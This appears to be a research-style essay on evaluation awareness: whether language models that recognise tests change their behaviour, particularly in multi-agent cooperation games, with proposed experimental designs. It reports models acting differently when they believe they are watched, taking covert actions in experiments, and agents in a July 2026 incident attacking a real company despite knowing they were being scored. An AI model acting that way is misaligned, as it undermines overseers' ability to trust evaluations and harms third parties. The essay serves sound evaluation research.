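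There is a good case that a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour much. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far shown only modest effects on its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing statements about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But they also cite experiments in which such changes affected how often models took covert actions, and others in which the direction of the effect varied by model. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't invalidate a result by itself, but a small effect in one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

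Perrault and Wilder also warn against dismissing behaviour as "not real" because a model was responding to what it thought people wanted. Models constantly guess what people want, including when their actions have real consequences. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident knew that a program was scoring them and still attacked a real company.

### From one agent to several

The results for Claude and QwQ-32B come from tests of single agents. They make it reasonable to suspect that recognising a test also changes how models behave in multi-agent games, but they can't show in which direction. In a blackmail scenario, it is obvious which answer the testers approve of. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model aiming for their approval might cooperate to seem kind or defect to seem rational. If it treats the other player as fictional, it also has less reason to give weight to that player's points.

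In a group, the effect also depends on whether the players recognise the same games as tests. Suppose that each of five players recognises 20 per cent of games as tests and defects in them, and that one defection ends cooperation for everyone. If the players recognise tests independently, cooperation survives in 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of games, but if they are copies of one model and always recognise the same games, it survives in 80 per cent. Testing one player alone would show a 20 per cent recognition rate in both cases.

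### Disguise, realism and openness

One remedy is to disguise the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) includes a version of tic-tac-toe played with the numbers 1 to 9, which can be arranged in a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15. Models played this and other disguised games about as well as the originals, which the paper interprets as a sign of reasoning rather than flawed memorisation. But the models often identified the original game from the disguised rules alone, and a model that translates those rules back into tic-tac-toe can still use what it has memorised about the game.

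New games with new payoffs protect better against recall, but they don't make the stakes seem real, because a new payoff table with two lettered options probably still looks like an exam. Donnelly and colleagues' model, when told that it belonged to the series that uses the section sign, added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers on a multiple-choice exam but to only 5 per cent of its answers to a set of harmful requests.

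Anthropic argues that testers need to see a model act in fully realistic, high-stakes settings, and that even a perfect understanding of its behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough. Testers have made some progress with coding agents, where frontier models have struggled to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Bargaining between agents is harder to simulate, because a convincing negotiation needs counterparties, documents and a history. Each added detail also makes the payoffs harder to identify, which makes it harder to trace a result to one rule.

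Studying records of real use removes the need to imitate it. A firm could check whether its purchasing agents keep agreements as often in its logs as in a matching game. Such logs still contain some tests, since users also probe models to see what they will do. More importantly, no logs exist for situations that have not happened yet, such as a conflict between advanced AI systems.

Researchers can also tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, did this by adding one sentence to every prompt in a task called Donation Bet. The sentence made almost all the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias. Telling the models gives them all the same information, but the result describes only how they behave when they know they are being watched. It is more useful when compared with results from the same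 task without the added sentence.

### Isolating the effect on cooperation

To test whether recognition changes cooperation, researchers could randomly assign versions of a game that have the same payoffs and goal and differ only in the signs of a test. In Perrault and Wilder's scenario, two additional versions would separate the influences that the declared evaluation combined:

| | No reward rule | Reward rule |
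|---|---|---|
| **No mention of an evaluation** | Existing baseline | New version |
| **Evaluation announced** | New version | Existing declared evaluation |

The difference between the two rows in either column would be the effect of the announcement with the goal held fixed. It would take about 400 independent decisions per version to reliably detect a change of 10 percentage points in a cooperation rate near 50 per cent.

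If the announcement made no difference, recognition might not affect cooperation, or the models might have recognised the test without being told. Perrault and Wilder expect highly capable models to recognise it anyway, because their environment is clearly simulated. The comparison therefore also needs a version with the same incentives that is realistic enough that models can't reliably tell it from real use. If models cooperated just as much in that version, recognition would probably not matter much for that game. If the level of cooperation differed, researchers would still have to check that the added realism hadn't changed something else, such as how well the models understood the payoffs. Repeating the comparison on successive model generations would show how much of a change in cooperation, like those that Affonso found, comes from better recognition.
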